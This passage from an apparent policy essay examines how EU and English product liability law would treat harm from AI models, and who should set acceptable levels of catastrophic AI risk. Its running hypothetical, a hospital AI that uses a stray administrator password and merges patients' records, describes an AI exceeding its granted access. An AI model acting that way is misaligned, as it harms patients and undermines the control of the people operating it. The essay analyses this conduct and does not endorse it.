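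Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 10, however, a court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm, or if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to. The maker can rebut each presumption.

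The first of these presumptions applies only to mandatory requirements, so breaking a voluntary code does not trigger it. Breaking the EU's AI Act might trigger it if courts accept the Act's duties as product safety requirements. But the Act's extra duties for the most capable models mainly concern large-scale risks, so the developer in the hospital case could argue that they were not meant to prevent a pharmacy error. The families would do better to argue that software that uses an administrator's password and merges patients' records has obviously malfunctioned.

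Article 11 does not list compliance with a voluntary code as a defence either. The closest defence applies when the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. If a law forced every model to act on a doctor's emergency order without checking it, and a patient died because the order was mistaken, the developer could use this defence because the law left it no choice. A voluntary code is not a legal requirement. Even a binding rule would rarely help, because a developer required to run at least two tests, for example, could still run a third.

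Another defence may be more promising for developers. It applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder to prove than that neither the company nor its competitors had noticed the defect. In the hospital case, the defence would fail if the developer's engineers had seen the model pick up stray passwords. It would probably also fail if nobody had seen this but an ordinary trial would have revealed it. A developer that still controls the model after release, for example through updates, also has to keep up with what others discover during that time. Member states can restrict or remove this defence.

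Compliance with a code can still be evidence. A developer could argue that independent experts wrote the code after considering what safety was achievable, and that people were entitled to expect no more. A court may take this argument into account, but it has to reach its own view, even if the developer is presumed to have obeyed the AI Act.

### Infected blood and artificial hips

Britain adopted the same test in 1987 and kept it after leaving the EU, and English courts applying it have had to decide how much weight to give a regulator's approval.

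In A v National Blood Authority (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which. The judge, Michael Burton, still ruled that the infected blood was defective, because the public had not been told of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections, what prevention would have cost, or how much good transfusions do. Under that approach, a regulator's approval would count for little if it rested on a judgment that the benefits outweighed the risks.

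Wilkes v DePuy (2016) was about an artificial hip whose steel stem broke about three years after surgery. The judge, Gary Hickinbottom, found no defect and thought Burton's approach too rigid. A court could weigh a product's risks against its benefits and, in some cases, ask whether a safer design was practical. Meeting regulatory standards was not a complete defence, but it could carry considerable weight because the regulator had set those standards at a level it thought safe.

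In Gee v DePuy (2018), more than 300 people sued over metal hips that could shed particles and damage the surrounding tissue. The judge, Geraldine Andrews, also treated regulatory approval as relevant but not decisive. The main question was whether patients with these hips were significantly more likely to need a replacement within ten years than patients with comparable hips, and she found that the claimants had not proved this.

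The later judges were right to consider regulatory approval, since a regulator may have studied far more evidence than a court can. But Hickinbottom's reason for respecting a standard applies only if somebody responsible for public safety chose the level of safety it requires. That doesn't happen when a developer writes its own threshold, or when a signatory to the EU's code proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Wilkes would therefore do little to help a developer that showed it had met either.

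Andrews's approach could help developers more, depending on what the model is compared with. If other AI models also misuse stray passwords, the hospital's model may look no worse than normal. It would look very dangerous compared with ordinary database software, which stops when it lacks permission. The second comparison seems fairer to the patients, because the hospital could have used ordinary software to remove duplicate entries. If no older software can do a task, a court might have to compare one AI model with another.

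### Who may set the risk for everyone else

A court can correct a lax threshold only after someone has suffered harm, which may be too late if the harm is catastrophic. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to it.

On the democratic view, the people exposed to a risk should decide how much of it is acceptable, through a legislature or a regulator accountable to one. A company that profits from a release is badly placed to judge how much risk other people should accept. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below their thresholds. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

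This cannot mean that everyone has a veto, because then nobody could build an airport. Even a majority vote leaves out people in other countries. Americans can elect a Congress that regulates AI companies in California, but the Australians in Noetel's survey cannot, though a catastrophe might harm them too.

Defenders of the expert answer reply that the public has neither the time nor the information to weigh such risks. They add that caution also harms people, since a ten-year delay might postpone a cure that would have saved millions. In Australia, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, thinks AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could waste the economic gains. But 72% of respondents in Noetel's survey wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

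The expert answer is strongest on questions of fact, such as how likely a disaster is and what it would cost to make it less likely. Experts have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should bear for a given benefit. AI experts also disagree about the facts by a factor of ten or more, as the estimates from 2% to 25% show.

British nuclear policy offers a way to combine the two. After a public inquiry into a proposed power station, the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public and Parliament could debate them. The regulator treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most an industry should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

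Noetel's lowest estimate of the risk from AI is a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of death would average about 1 in 3,700 a year, well above the British limit. If it killed one person in ten, the risk would be about 1 in 37,000, which is within the limit but far above the "broadly acceptable" level. These averages understate the stakes, because losing a tenth of humanity at once would be far worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century.

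No legislature has set a figure like this for AI. Until one does, developers have to set their own thresholds, and it is better that they publish them than keep them private. Those thresholds may be sensible. But a developer that stays below its own threshold has kept within a level of risk that it chose for other people, and those people are entitled to ask for less risk.
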